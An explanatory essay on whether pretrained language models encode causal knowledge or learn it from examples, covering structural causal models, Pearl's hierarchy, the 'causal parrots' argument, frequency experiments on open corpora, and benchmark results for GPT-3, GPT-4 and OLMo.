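# Do pretrained language models encode causality, or do they learn it from data and examples?

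## What it would mean for a language model to encode causality

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Products such as ChatGPT run on large language models. People ask them causal questions, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and the answers are often right. Researchers disagree about where the right answers come from. The model may have acquired some general competence with cause and effect from the text it trained on. It may be repeating causal statements from that text. Or it may have gained little of use from that text and learned what it needed from worked examples that came with the task.

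The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what the words mean. In this literature, "causality" can mean any of three fairly different abilities, and "inherent" also has three meanings. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models "inherently encode causality" without contradicting each other.

### Pretraining and how researchers test its results

Pretraining is the stage that produces the basic model. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then works through a very large collection of text, and at every position it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens that came earlier. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Xiao and Zhu (2025),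 in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the aim as finding the weights θ that maximise

Σ log Pr_θ(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position in every training text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answers. Causes appear nowhere in the formula. If the collection contains many sentences about cold mountain villages, the network gets better at predicting "cold" in that setting, and whatever it can do with causal questions grew out of predictions like that one.

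A researcher can then test the model on a task in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only a description of the task, such as a question about whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes a handful of solved examples, such as three other pairs of variables with the cause identified in each. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns from those examples lasts only as long as the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a set of task examples, which changes its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that fine-tuning usually took thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and showed that larger models could do much more with only a few.

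A good zero-shot score on genuinely new questions is fairly easy to interpret, since the model must already have had the ability. A bad score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or may have it but fail to work out what the question calls for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the zero-shot setting as "unfairly hard" in some cases. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) lists the same problem among its limitations, since its experiments could not show whether the models had never learned causal patterns or had learned them but could not apply them.

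When a model succeeds at a task after seeing a few examples, the examples may have taught it something new, or they may only have indicated which of its existing abilities the task needs, which researchers call elicitation. The GPT-3 paper defined its terms to stay neutral on this question. Xiao and Zhu report a common understanding that pretraining supplies the abilities and a comparatively small amount of supervision activates them. That view is about language models in general, so applying it to causal tasks requires separate evidence.

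Released chat models complicate the question because, after pretraining, their makers fine-tune them on instructions with suitable responses and then train them on human ratings of their answers. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), training on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance. A zero-shot test of a chat product therefore measures the combined effect of pretraining and everything the company did afterwards.

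### Three abilities that go by the name of causality

Altitude and temperature are a common example in causal research. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) includes them, with German weather data, in its collection of variable pairs whose causal direction is known. Places get roughly one degree Celsius colder for every 100 metres of height. We know that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, because lifting a thermometer with a balloon changes its reading, while heating a village does not change its altitude.

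In one sense, a language model encodes causality if it can answer questions about causal facts correctly, for example that altitude affects temperature but temperature does not affect altitude. It can learn such facts from text, without any measurements. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the same example. A scientist can infer the relation from paired measurements of altitude and temperature, but it also appears as a sentence in Wikipedia, which language models train on.

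Putting a given causal relation into words is a different ability. For example, the model receives an arrow from "altitude" to "temperature", marked as a decrease, and has to write something like "the higher you go, the colder it gets". The mark is the arrow's polarity, and a sentence in which temperature rises with altitude gets it wrong. The model doesn't have to judge whether the relation is true. *Narrating Causal Graphs with Large Language Models* (Phatak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies this task and describes it as simpler than working out which way an arrow points or discovering the whole graph. In some runs the polarity is hidden and the model has to supply it, which brings the task closer to a test of factual knowledge.

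Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define causal inference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Suppose a town plans to move its weather station 500 metres up the hillside and wants to use records from existing stations to work out how much colder the readings will be. It could start by comparing high stations with low ones. But in the German data the mountains are all in the south and far from the sea, which also affects temperature, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with height. To separate the effect of height from that of location, someone first has to state what influences what.

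Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model could state the altitude fact in many languages and still fail the weather station problem. Phatak and colleagues attribute some of the field's seemingly contradictory findings to differences in the tasks that studies use.

### Structural causal models and confounding

Causal inference has a standard mathematical language. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as four things: the variables that the model explains, background variables that it leaves unexplained, one equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background. For altitude A and temperature T the equations could be

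A ← U_A,  T ← f(A, U_T),

where U_A and U_T stand for everything else that bears on each variable. The arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left. Rearranging T's equation to solve for A may be valid algebra, but it gives no recipe for moving a mountain.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, do(A = 1000) means that somebody has put the thermometer at an altitude of 1,000 metres, and the temperature T still follows from its own equation. Under do(T = 20), the temperature changes but the altitude does not. It is easy to confuse P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be x, with P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x for everyone.

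The two can differ when a third factor, called a confounder, influences both X and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example of a drug where the difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which doctors can't see. Hypertension occurs in 95% of the resistant patients and in none of the others. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The numbers for 2,000 patients are as follows.

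| | Treated | Of whom survived | Untreated | Of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 430 | 430 | 70 | 49 |
| Not resistant | 150 | 0 | 1,350 | 405 |
| All | 580 | 430 (74%) | 1,420 | 454 (32%) |

Anyone reading only the bottom row would think the drug more than doubles the chance of survival. But if all 2,000 patients took it, the 500 resistant patients would live and the other 1,500 would die, so survival would be 25%. If nobody took it, 350 resistant patients and 450 others would live, which is 40%. Giving the drug to everyone would therefore lower survival by 15 percentage points.

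The arithmetic behind the reversal is short. Write R for resistance. The observed rate among the treated averages over the kinds of patient who got the drug, and the interventional rate averages over the kinds of patient there are:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=1, R=r) · P(R=r | X=1) = 1 × 0.74 + 0 × 0.26 = 0.74

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=1, R=r) · P(R=r) = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

Only the weights differ. Resistant people make up a quarter of the population but three quarters of those treated, because resistance leads to hypertension, which leads to a prescription.

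The hospital can't observe resistance, so it can't use the second formula directly. It can still get the right answer if it knows how its doctors decide whom to treat. Their prescriptions depend only on hypertension and chance, so treated and untreated patients are comparable within each hypertension group. All treated patients with hypertension survive, as do about 1.6% of treated patients without it. Weighting those rates by each group's share of the population gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 ≈ 0.25 again. The hospital can't justify this calculation from the records alone, because it depends on knowing what causes what.

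### Pearl's three levels and the causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, as in P(Y | X = x). Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, as in P(Y | do(X = x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened to particular cases had things gone differently. In the drug example, the drug would have saved only 21 of the 966 patients who went untreated and died, or about 2%, and these were the resistant ones. It would have killed 405 of the 454 who went untreated and lived. The doctors were therefore choosing quite well, even though treating everybody would have done great harm. No trial can check such answers directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains that a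 randomised trial can estimate interventional quantities, while counterfactual ones need the structural equations or at least some of their properties.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that information from a lower level almost never answers the questions at a higher one. "Almost never" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level determines a higher one is zero. Observational data never determine the effects of all interventions, because for every structural causal model there is another that produces the same data but different effects of some intervention.

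They give a small example of two worlds that produce the same records but differ in what treatment does. In the first, treatment and recovery are independent coin flips, so a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treated or not and recovered or not. Treatment has no effect, and giving it to everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half. In the second, a quarter of patients would recover only if treated, but they never take the treatment. The records still show a quarter of patients in each combination, yet giving everyone the treatment raises the recovery rate to three quarters. A larger sample would not distinguish the two worlds, because both produce the same distribution of records.

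This result shows that causal conclusions need causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof that causal inference is impossible. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the extra information needed to get from observations to interventions. For some families of models with n yes-or-no variables, that information grows with the square of n. Knowing the causal graph closes this gap, provided that every relevant combination of circumstances has some chance of occurring. Hidden common causes can reopen part of it, as they do in the world where treatment works but the patients it would help never take it.

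A network trained only to predict text may be able to go beyond the level of association. The theorem concerns records of the variables themselves, such as lists of heights and temperatures, but text also contains statements about interventions, such as trial results, warning labels and physics lessons. Zečević and colleagues call this a possible loophole in the theorem, because the causal assumptions it requires may appear as sentences in the training data.

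### Three meanings of "inherent"

Phatak and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 "does not inherently encode causality". In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) find that the mechanism of predicting each token from earlier ones is "not inherently causal". The wording is similar, but the first claim is about what a particular model encodes, while the second is about how models predict text.

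In its strictest sense, "inherent" would mean present in the architecture before any training, when the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The argument from Chi and colleagues comes closest to this sense. Next-token prediction follows word order, which often differs from causal order, as in "the school closed because of heavy rain," where the effect comes first. ("Causal" masking in these networks only means that later tokens are hidden.) This is good reason to think that the architecture gives a model no built-in advantage in learning causality. It is a much weaker reason to think that a model can't learn causality through training, and Chi and colleagues allow that a model which has seen the same content in many phrasings may still infer the right relation in some complex cases.

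Phatak and colleagues instead say a model inherently encodes causality if the ability is in its pretrained weights and works without examples. They therefore base their claim on zero-shot scores, which makes the claim ambiguous because a bad zero-shot score is ambiguous.

In the most demanding sense, encoding causality means that the weights hold a general rule and not just individual facts. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives an example. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but temperature should depend on altitude in much the same way in both countries because the physics is the same. Someone who has learned the mechanism in one country can use it in the other. Chi and colleagues make a related distinction between "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the weights or the prompt, and "level-2" reasoning, which can also deduce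 causal knowledge that is new to the model.

One way to test for a rule is to remove any fact that could do its work. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, generate problems from made-up worlds. In their sample problem, traffic congestion directly affects "appearance", which is high with probability 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high had congestion been high. No confounder exists in this world, so the answer is a subtraction, and no encyclopedia contains it. (The printed key gives 0.3847 and "yes", having subtracted the high-congestion figure from the low one. On a plain reading of the question the answer is "no".)

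Everything in a pretrained model, apart from its architecture and random starting values, came from data. So the question of whether an ability is inherent or came from the training data depends on what "inherent" means. If it means present in the untrained architecture, the two options exclude each other. If it means available in the pretrained model without examples, an ability can be inherent and still have come entirely from text, and the remaining question is whether the model needs further examples from the user. If it means having a general rule, the ability still came from data, and the question is whether the model learned many separate statements or a procedure that also works on cases the text never covered.

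Zečević and colleagues hold that language models repeat causal statements from their training text and do no causal inference. Experiments by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan (2023), summarised in the survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), support the view that large-scale pretraining gives a model causal competence that it can use without worked examples. Phatak and colleagues hold that a pretrained model does not encode causality but can learn it satisfactorily from a few examples.

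## The view that models repeat causal statements from their training text

Judea Pearl once dismissed large pretrained models on social media as "castles in the air". Zečević and colleagues set out to explain why such models, which supposedly had no understanding of causality, still answered some causal questions correctly. People have already worked out many causal relations and written them down, and a model trained on that text can repeat the conclusions without having inferred them. On this view such models are "causal parrots", a term adapted from "stochastic parrots", an earlier nickname for language models.

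This explanation is attractive because it assumes no ability beyond predicting text, which the network is already trained to do. It also accounts for the network's mistakes, since a lot of text about causes is false, and a model that learns from all of it will be right in some places and wrong in others. Under this explanation, every correct answer would be what Chi and colleagues later called level-1 reasoning, or retrieval.

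### How text can answer an interventional question

In 2012 Franz Messerli published figures showing that countries which eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head. The correlation was 0.791, with Switzerland at the top. Hardly anyone thinks that chocolate wins prizes, and national wealth is the obvious common cause. Zečević and colleagues turn this into a toy model in which everything is either high (1) or low (0). Let Z be wealth, and let Z, E₁ and E₂ be fair coin flips:

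X = Z ∧ E₁ (chocolate),  Y = Z ∧ E₂ (laureates).

The sign ∧ means "and", so a country eats a lot of chocolate only if it is rich and its own chocolate coin comes up heads. Now suppose somebody ships chocolate to every country. What is the probability that a country has many laureates? The shipment replaces the equation for X and leaves the one for Y alone, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1) = ½ × ½ = ¼.

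From records of chocolate and prizes, we would put a high-consumption country's chance of having many laureates at ½, because every such country is rich and half of the rich countries have many laureates. As in the earlier example of treatment and recovery, the same records could come from a world in which chocolate actually raised that chance from 1/6 to ½, and we could not tell the two worlds apart with any amount of such data.

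A sentence from a reliable source could supply the answer. If it states that wealth drives both chocolate consumption and prizes, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes, the answer is ¼. Zečević and colleagues formalize this with a second structural causal model that has a single variable, W. The value of W is the causal graph of the first model, written as a grid of zeros and ones with a 1 for each arrow. The grid has a 1 for wealth to chocolate, a 1 for wealth to laureates, and a 0 for chocolate to laureates. Observing W is therefore enough to learn that forcing X to 1 leaves Y at its usual rate.

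A structural causal model M₂ is a meta structural causal model with respect to another model, M₁, if we can use the observational distribution of M₂ to answer questions about the interventional distributions of M₁. On this view, training text is a large set of observations from some meta model whose variables are statements about causes.

The causal hierarchy theorem still holds for text, but it applies to the sentences. The statement "altitude affects temperature" and the answer "yes" to the matching question tend to occur together. Neither causes the other, since both reflect the same physical reality, which is their confounder. A network can learn this correlation like any other, without going beyond the level of association, yet it has then learned a fact about interventions on thermometers. The causal assumption that the theorem requires came from whoever took the measurements and wrote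 them up.

The loophole that Zečević and colleagues pointed out keeps the theorem from settling the dispute, although their conclusion lists the theorem among the reasons to believe that language models are not causal.

The chocolate example also has a gap, and much of the disagreement is about it. The number ¼ appears nowhere in W. Deriving it requires the graph, the ordinary rate of laureates, and the rule that intervening on something that isn't a cause changes nothing. The paper rightly calls this last step a simple exercise, but it is an exercise in causal inference, and a network that had memorised the graph would still have to do it. If the text happened to contain the answer, the network would only need to recall it, and if the text contained a statistics course, the network might learn the rule. Text can therefore contain everything that causal inference needs, but the construction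 leaves open how much of it a network learns.

### The correlation of causal facts

The central claim is a conjecture, which Zečević and colleagues name correlation of causal facts. Let Q be a causal question about M₁, A its correct answer as found in the meta model, and f the language model. Then

f(Q) = A ⟺ f(Q) minimises training error.

They make a stronger claim in words than in the formula. They say that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and giving that fact is the best response under the training objective. The formula doesn't imply "only because", since a network that had learned a general rule and applied it to a question in its training text would also minimise its error there.

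The paper proves that meta models exist, which takes only one constructed example. Proving the conjecture would also require identifying the meta model behind the causal statements in a real training collection, showing that those statements are the best available answers in terms of training loss, and showing that language models give them. The paper describes the first two steps as "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate" and tests only the third. Its abstract therefore claims much more than the paper proves when it says that language models "cannot be causal". A model with real causal competence would also give the correct facts, so correct answers can't show whether a model has that competence or is repeating its training text, though the pattern of its errors might.

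Under this conjecture, a model that gets better at causal problems after fine-tuning on them has also picked up correlations, this time from the new examples. The view is therefore hard to refute with any test whose answers resemble something in the pretraining or fine-tuning data.

Some of the disagreement is also about what "causal" means. Zečević and colleagues write that a machine learning model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. A model that only repeats causal statements from its training text can meet that definition. They deny that such a model has understanding, as opposed to knowledge, but grant in an appendix that the difference may not be visible from a model's output.

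### Tests on GPT-3, Luminous, OPT and GPT-4

The researchers tested GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous, and Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT, all available in 2022. They later added GPT-4.

One set of 20 questions tested causal chains, such as whether A causes C, given that A causes B and B causes C. Nine questions covered chains of two to ten variables. Four asked about part of a chain, such as whether B causes E, so that a model couldn't answer by matching the first and last letters. Seven shuffled the statements or used random letters. A second set of 15 questions used words, some real ("poles melting") and some invented ("Quab", "Blaong", "Wahrg"). A third set asked 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table if a ball rolls off it. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the columns marked "with examples" give each model's best result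 when the prompt included worked solutions.

| | Letter chains | Letter chains, with examples | Word chains | Word chains, with examples | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45 | 100 | 33 | 73 | 61 |
| Luminous | 50 | 75 | 47 | 60 | 11 |
| OPT | 20 | 80 | 27 | 67 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | – | 87 | 100 | 92 |

The models' errors on letter chains look like those of a system without a rule. GPT-3 was right with three, four, five and eight variables but wrong with six and seven. Luminous was right with six to nine and wrong with three to five. Someone who understood that effects pass along a chain wouldn't solve a chain of nine variables but fail on one of three.

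However, "yes" is the right answer to 75% of the letter-chain questions, so a program that always printed "yes" would have beaten all three older models. OPT often just repeated the question. Much of what the test recorded was a failure to answer, which is weak evidence about what the model had learned about causes.

Scores rose sharply when the prompt included worked examples, which show the model what format to use. But Zečević and colleagues warn that this increase is weak evidence of understanding. In some settings, the examples led Luminous and OPT to give the same answer to every question, which scores well on this set without any improvement in understanding. The examples also spell out the reasoning ("Because X causes Y and Y causes Z, X causes Z"), so a model can copy the steps and change only the letters. Once the prompt contains the steps of a solution, they argue, nobody can tell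 whether the model understood the task or copied what it was shown. They would accept only success without examples as a sign of understanding.

That is a reasonable precaution, but it relies heavily on zero-shot prompts, and one of the paper's own physics questions shows how easily a change in wording can alter the answer. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, all three older models chose the metal. When the prompt instead said that most people give that answer, "but in reality", GPT-3 continued that they weigh the same. The new wording hinted that the obvious answer was wrong but added no information about physics.

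GPT-4 got all 20 letter chains right without any examples. The researchers warn that the letter chains and the physics questions may have been in its training data, though they say they have no way to prove it. A workshop version of the paper with some of the questions was already public when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and the researchers had also submitted their questions through OpenAI's interface, under terms that let the company use them.

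They don't flag the word chains in this way. There, GPT-4 got all six questions about invented words such as "Quab" right without examples, while GPT-3 got none right. If GPT-4 hadn't met these questions before, then in this small case it gave correct answers that its training data didn't contain. A defender of the parrot view can reply that the prompt supplied the facts and that the pattern "A causes B, B causes C" is common in writing. But a pattern that works for any A, B and C is a rule, though a very simple one. Six questions are also weak evidence either way.

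The other main experiment needed only recall. The researchers asked about every pair of variables in six small systems whose causal graphs are known, or at least agreed on. They asked about each pair in both directions and in five wordings, from "Are X and Y causally related?" to "Does X influence Y?". This gave ten questions for altitude and temperature, and a hundred for a five-variable graph about cancer. They then counted the missing, superfluous and reversed arrows in the graph produced by the answers.

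The models found this task hard, though it should have been easy if they recite causal facts from Wikipedia. On altitude and temperature, where the true graph has a single arrow, GPT-3 averaged 0.8 errors. Its scores are what it would get by answering "yes" to only one question in ten, with that "yes" being correct. On the cancer graph it averaged 7 errors, and GPT-4 averaged 7.4. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3 on only one of the five graphs for which both have scores. But it did better on all five by the F1 score, which rewards finding true arrows and penalises false ones. GPT-3 had kept its error count down partly by answering "no" so often.

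GPT-4 has no score on the sixth graph, a textbook example in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm and the neighbours John and Mary may phone. It replied that it had no information about who John and Mary were. That is a sensible reply to the question as posed, but not what one would expect from a model that repeats a textbook it was trained on.

To test how well deliberate recitation would work, Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and wrote each one in five wordings and in both directions. For each question, they used a GPT-3 model that turns text into lists of numbers to find the most similar sentence in this collection, then answered based on whether that sentence put the cause and effect in the correct order. The collection includes "smoking" causing "cancer", and the method identified that causal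 link correctly in all five wordings. Errors on the cancer graph fell from 7 to 5.8. Where the researchers couldn't confirm that ConceptNet contained a relevant fact, the answers were as unreliable as before.

Models can answer by repeating a causal fact when it is in their training text, but the models of 2022 did even this badly. The paper concludes that they may be causal parrots "but rather underwhelming ones". These tests don't trace any answer to a particular sentence in the training text, because nobody outside the companies could search the text used to train GPT-3 or GPT-4.

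### Counting causal statements in open training data

That search was possible for two models, OLMo and BLOOM, because they were released with their training text. OLMo learned from Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens, and BLOOM learned from ROOTS, a multilingual collection. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied both in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*. They conclude that models recognise causal relations that occur often in the training text but have only a limited ability to generalise to new or rare ones. The first version of the study, *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024), gives the counts and experiments in detail.

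The researchers searched Dolma for 21 phrasings of each relation, such as "X causes Y", "X leads to Y" and "Y is a result of X". It contains 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Some of the 99 may not be claims, since a heading such as "Lung cancer causes: smoking, radon" would match if the search ignored punctuation. For every reversed statement, Dolma contains about 9 to 26 correct ones, depending on which of the study's three groups of relations is counted. A model that repeated whichever direction was more common in its training text would therefore do very well on these relations.

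Feng and colleagues grouped the relations by number of mentions and calculated the average accuracy in each group, using the versions of OLMo and BLOOM with about 7 billion weights. Both models generally did better on relations with more mentions. For OLMo on causal graphs from medicine, climate science and car insurance, the correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.85. On a set of 814 well-attested relations from the web, OLMo's correlation between mentions and F1 was only 0.32, but the correlation between their rank orders was 0.97, because scores rose consistently with mentions but not in a straight line. The gap between the two correlations on that set was wider for BLOOM, at 0.07 and 0.81.

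These correlations describe averages over a few bands, and averaging hides most of the scatter among individual relations. They may also be confounded. Relations that people mention often tend to be simple and familiar, and a model might get them right for those reasons rather than because of the repetition.

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by setting it themselves. They made up 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted statements of them between the sentences of 100,000 documents from Dolma. Each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They then fine-tuned OLMo on the documents and asked it about the relations. Accuracy rose at every step from 0 to 1,000, and its correlation with the number of insertions was 0.97. Familiarity can't explain this result, because the things were invented for the study.

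A companion experiment kept 1,000 correct statements of each relation and added up to 1,000 that reversed or denied it. OLMo's confidence, measured as the share of repeated answers that were "yes", tended to fall as the contradictions accumulated. (One of the 21 phrasings in the "correct" set, that the cause "is impacted by" the effect, states the relation backwards. It is unlikely to have changed the trend.)

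This is the best evidence for the view that models repeat their training text, and it comes from changing that text, not just observing it. But it concerns fine-tuning on one small model, and OLMo did poorly even on relations that appeared many times in its training text. On the 814 web relations, without examples, it was right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It answered "yes" to 97% of the true relations and also to about 80% of the reversed ones. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) notes that other researchers have found the same tendency to assign causes where there are none.

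### What follows from a frequency effect

The insertions show that OLMo can learn causal facts from text and that repetition helps. It doesn't follow that models only store sentences and have no general grasp of causality.

OLMo had no basis for answering questions about the relations that Feng and colleagues inserted zero times into its training data. Nobody else would either, because no principle of causal inference implies that blaonges cause golonekes. Particular causal facts must come from measurement or testimony. Even an epidemiologist who had mastered Pearl's calculus would know more about smoking than about an obscure solvent, because more people have studied and described smoking. We should therefore expect frequency effects both from a model that only repeats its training text and from a competent reasoner that learns facts by reading.

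Frequency effects also appear in statements that aren't about causes. Ai2 (2025) describes work led by Yuan He at Oxford on pairs of sentences that state the same fact with the names swapped. One sentence might give Raúl Maradona as Diego's sibling, for example, and the other Diego as Raúl's. Models often prefer one order, and the preference tracks how often the names occur in Dolma, the training corpus for Ai2's OLMo models.

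To test whether a model has learned a causal rule, one would have to keep the facts fixed and ask for something that follows from them. For example, one could insert the statements that blaonges cause golonekes and that golonekes cause a third thing, never mention the first and third together, and then ask about those two. Varying the number of repetitions of a single statement can't test this. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* comes closer by training models on observations from artificial structural causal models. The models learned individual mechanisms but struggled to combine them into new chains. This supports the view that models repeat causal statements more directly than any count of sentences does, because the models had learned the mechanisms needed for the inference and still failed to make it.

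Evidence from new scientific findings also supports this view, but less clearly. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on widely used benchmark graphs and significantly worse results on graphs taken from research published after a model's training ended. A model that repeated its training text would do worse on the newer graphs, but so would one that did not, because frontier results are harder to guess than textbook ones, for people as well as for models.

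By contrast, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2025), in *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables*, gave models a causal graph and asked them to suggest backdoor variables between a cause and its effect. An analyst must adjust for these variables to remove confounding, as the hospital had to adjust for hypertension. The models did this well, and Sheth and colleagues argue that stored associations between pairs of things would not be enough, because the answer depends on the whole graph.

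Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are hard to explain as repetition. They took causal relations that usually hold and added scenarios in which they do or don't. For instance, soaking in a hot spring usually causes relaxation, but not if the water is painfully hot. A model that only repeated the common statement would give the same answer in every scenario. On relations from the causal graphs, GPT-4o answered "yes" 69% of the time with no scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, which may have made its own results look better, but OLMo's rate also fell, from 65% with no scenario to 42% with an unfavourable one. The rate for BLOOM, generally the least accurate of the six models tested, barely changed, from 63% to 60%.

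## The view that pretraining gives models causal competence

Much of the case for this view rests on *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), by Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan. They asked OpenAI's models which of two things causes the other, what would have happened if events had gone differently, and whether a given cause was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. The models did well on many of these questions without any worked examples.

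### Finding the direction of a cause from names alone

The collection that includes altitude and temperature, known as the Tübingen pairs, has 108 pairs of variables. Researchers built it to test statistical algorithms, which see two columns of numbers and have to work out which one is the cause. That is hard because any joint distribution can be split up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y).

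The first version describes the case where X causes Y, and the second describes the case where Y causes X. Both fit the data equally well, so an algorithm can only choose between them by making an extra assumption, for instance about the shape of the noise distribution.

Kıcıman and colleagues gave the models the names of the variables but not the data. In a typical prompt of this kind, quoted in *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the model has to say whether it is more likely that lung cancer causes smoking or that smoking causes lung cancer. The models beat the best statistical methods, with accuracies of up to 97% according to *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The comparison was uneven, though, because relabelling the columns "A" and "B" would have left the models with no information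 to use without changing the algorithms' results.

*Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024) collects scores for several generations of OpenAI's models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the Tübingen pairs and on a more specialised set about the causes of neuropathic pain.

| | Tübingen pairs | Neuropathic pain |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 48 | 38 |
| text-davinci-001 | 50 | 50 |
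| text-davinci-002 | 79 | 52 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | – | 78 |

These figures are a problem for the view that causal competence comes from pretraining alone. The model called davinci is GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining, and it did no better than chance. The later models were also trained to follow instructions, but that alone can't explain the improvement, since text-davinci-001 had such training and still scored 50%. Scores rose with text-davinci-002, but we can't tell from them whether the cause was its pretraining or the training that followed. Davinci may also have encoded many of the answers but failed to interpret the question.

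Offering two directions to choose from also makes the task easier, because it reveals that a causal link exists. Models are worse at judging whether there is a link at all. OLMo, for example, answered "yes" to most reversed relations. GPT-4 has the same weakness to a lesser degree on COPA, a set of 1,000 everyday questions that each give an event and two possible causes or effects. It was right 90% of the time when choosing between the two, and 80% when it had to answer yes or no.

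### Counterfactuals and the causes of particular events

Examples did little to help GPT-4 on everyday questions and sometimes lowered its scores. In Ma's figures, it scored 90% on COPA, 97% with an added instruction and no examples, 93% with one example, and 80% with three. On CRASS, a set of about 275 counterfactual questions, it scored 91% with a plain question and 70% with three examples. (The CRASS scores come from other evaluations, not from Kıcıman and colleagues.) If the examples were supplying the competence, we would expect adding them to raise the scores.

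The pattern reverses when the answer requires calculation. When GPT-4 had to calculate the average effect of a treatment from stated probabilities, it was right 60% of the time with a plain question and 93% of the time when the prompt included worked reasoning. So without examples, GPT-4 seems to be competent mostly at judging familiar situations, and much less at carrying out Pearl's calculations.

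Questions about necessary and sufficient causes fall between the two. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have brought the outcome about in the circumstances. Suppose a spark sets off an explosion in a kitchen full of gas. The explosion needed the spark, the gas and the oxygen in the air, but an investigator will name the leak or the spark, not the oxygen. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal, and Ma cites Kıcıman and colleagues on how this habit is used in legal cases. An equation for the explosion does not show which input was abnormal, but text is full of that sort of information, which gives a language model an advantage over conventional causal methods here. GPT-4 scored 93% on one set of questions about what caused an event.

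Kıcıman and colleagues drew fairly modest conclusions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, say that Kıcıman and colleagues studied what models know about real causal structure and suggested using that knowledge as a prior, or starting assumption, when analyzing data. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that answers could change with the wording of the prompt. Wan and colleagues list them among researchers who suspect that models mainly learn correlations between causal facts. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, similarly argued that models could answer from existing knowledge like "combined domain experts", but could not yet discover anything satisfactorily.

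People seem to find this knowledge convincing. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024) asked questionnaire participants to judge causal graphs from different sources. Participants rated GPT-4's graphs the most accurate, just ahead of those by human experts and far ahead of those from causal machine learning. This is good evidence that GPT-4's graphs are plausible, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because the participants may share the common sense that GPT-4 picked up from text.

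### How much memory can explain

The Tübingen pairs had been public for years when OpenAI trained these models, and Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised them. Such a test can show that the dataset was in a model's training data, but not where a particular answer came from. A model that can recite the file may still have learned independently that altitude affects temperature.

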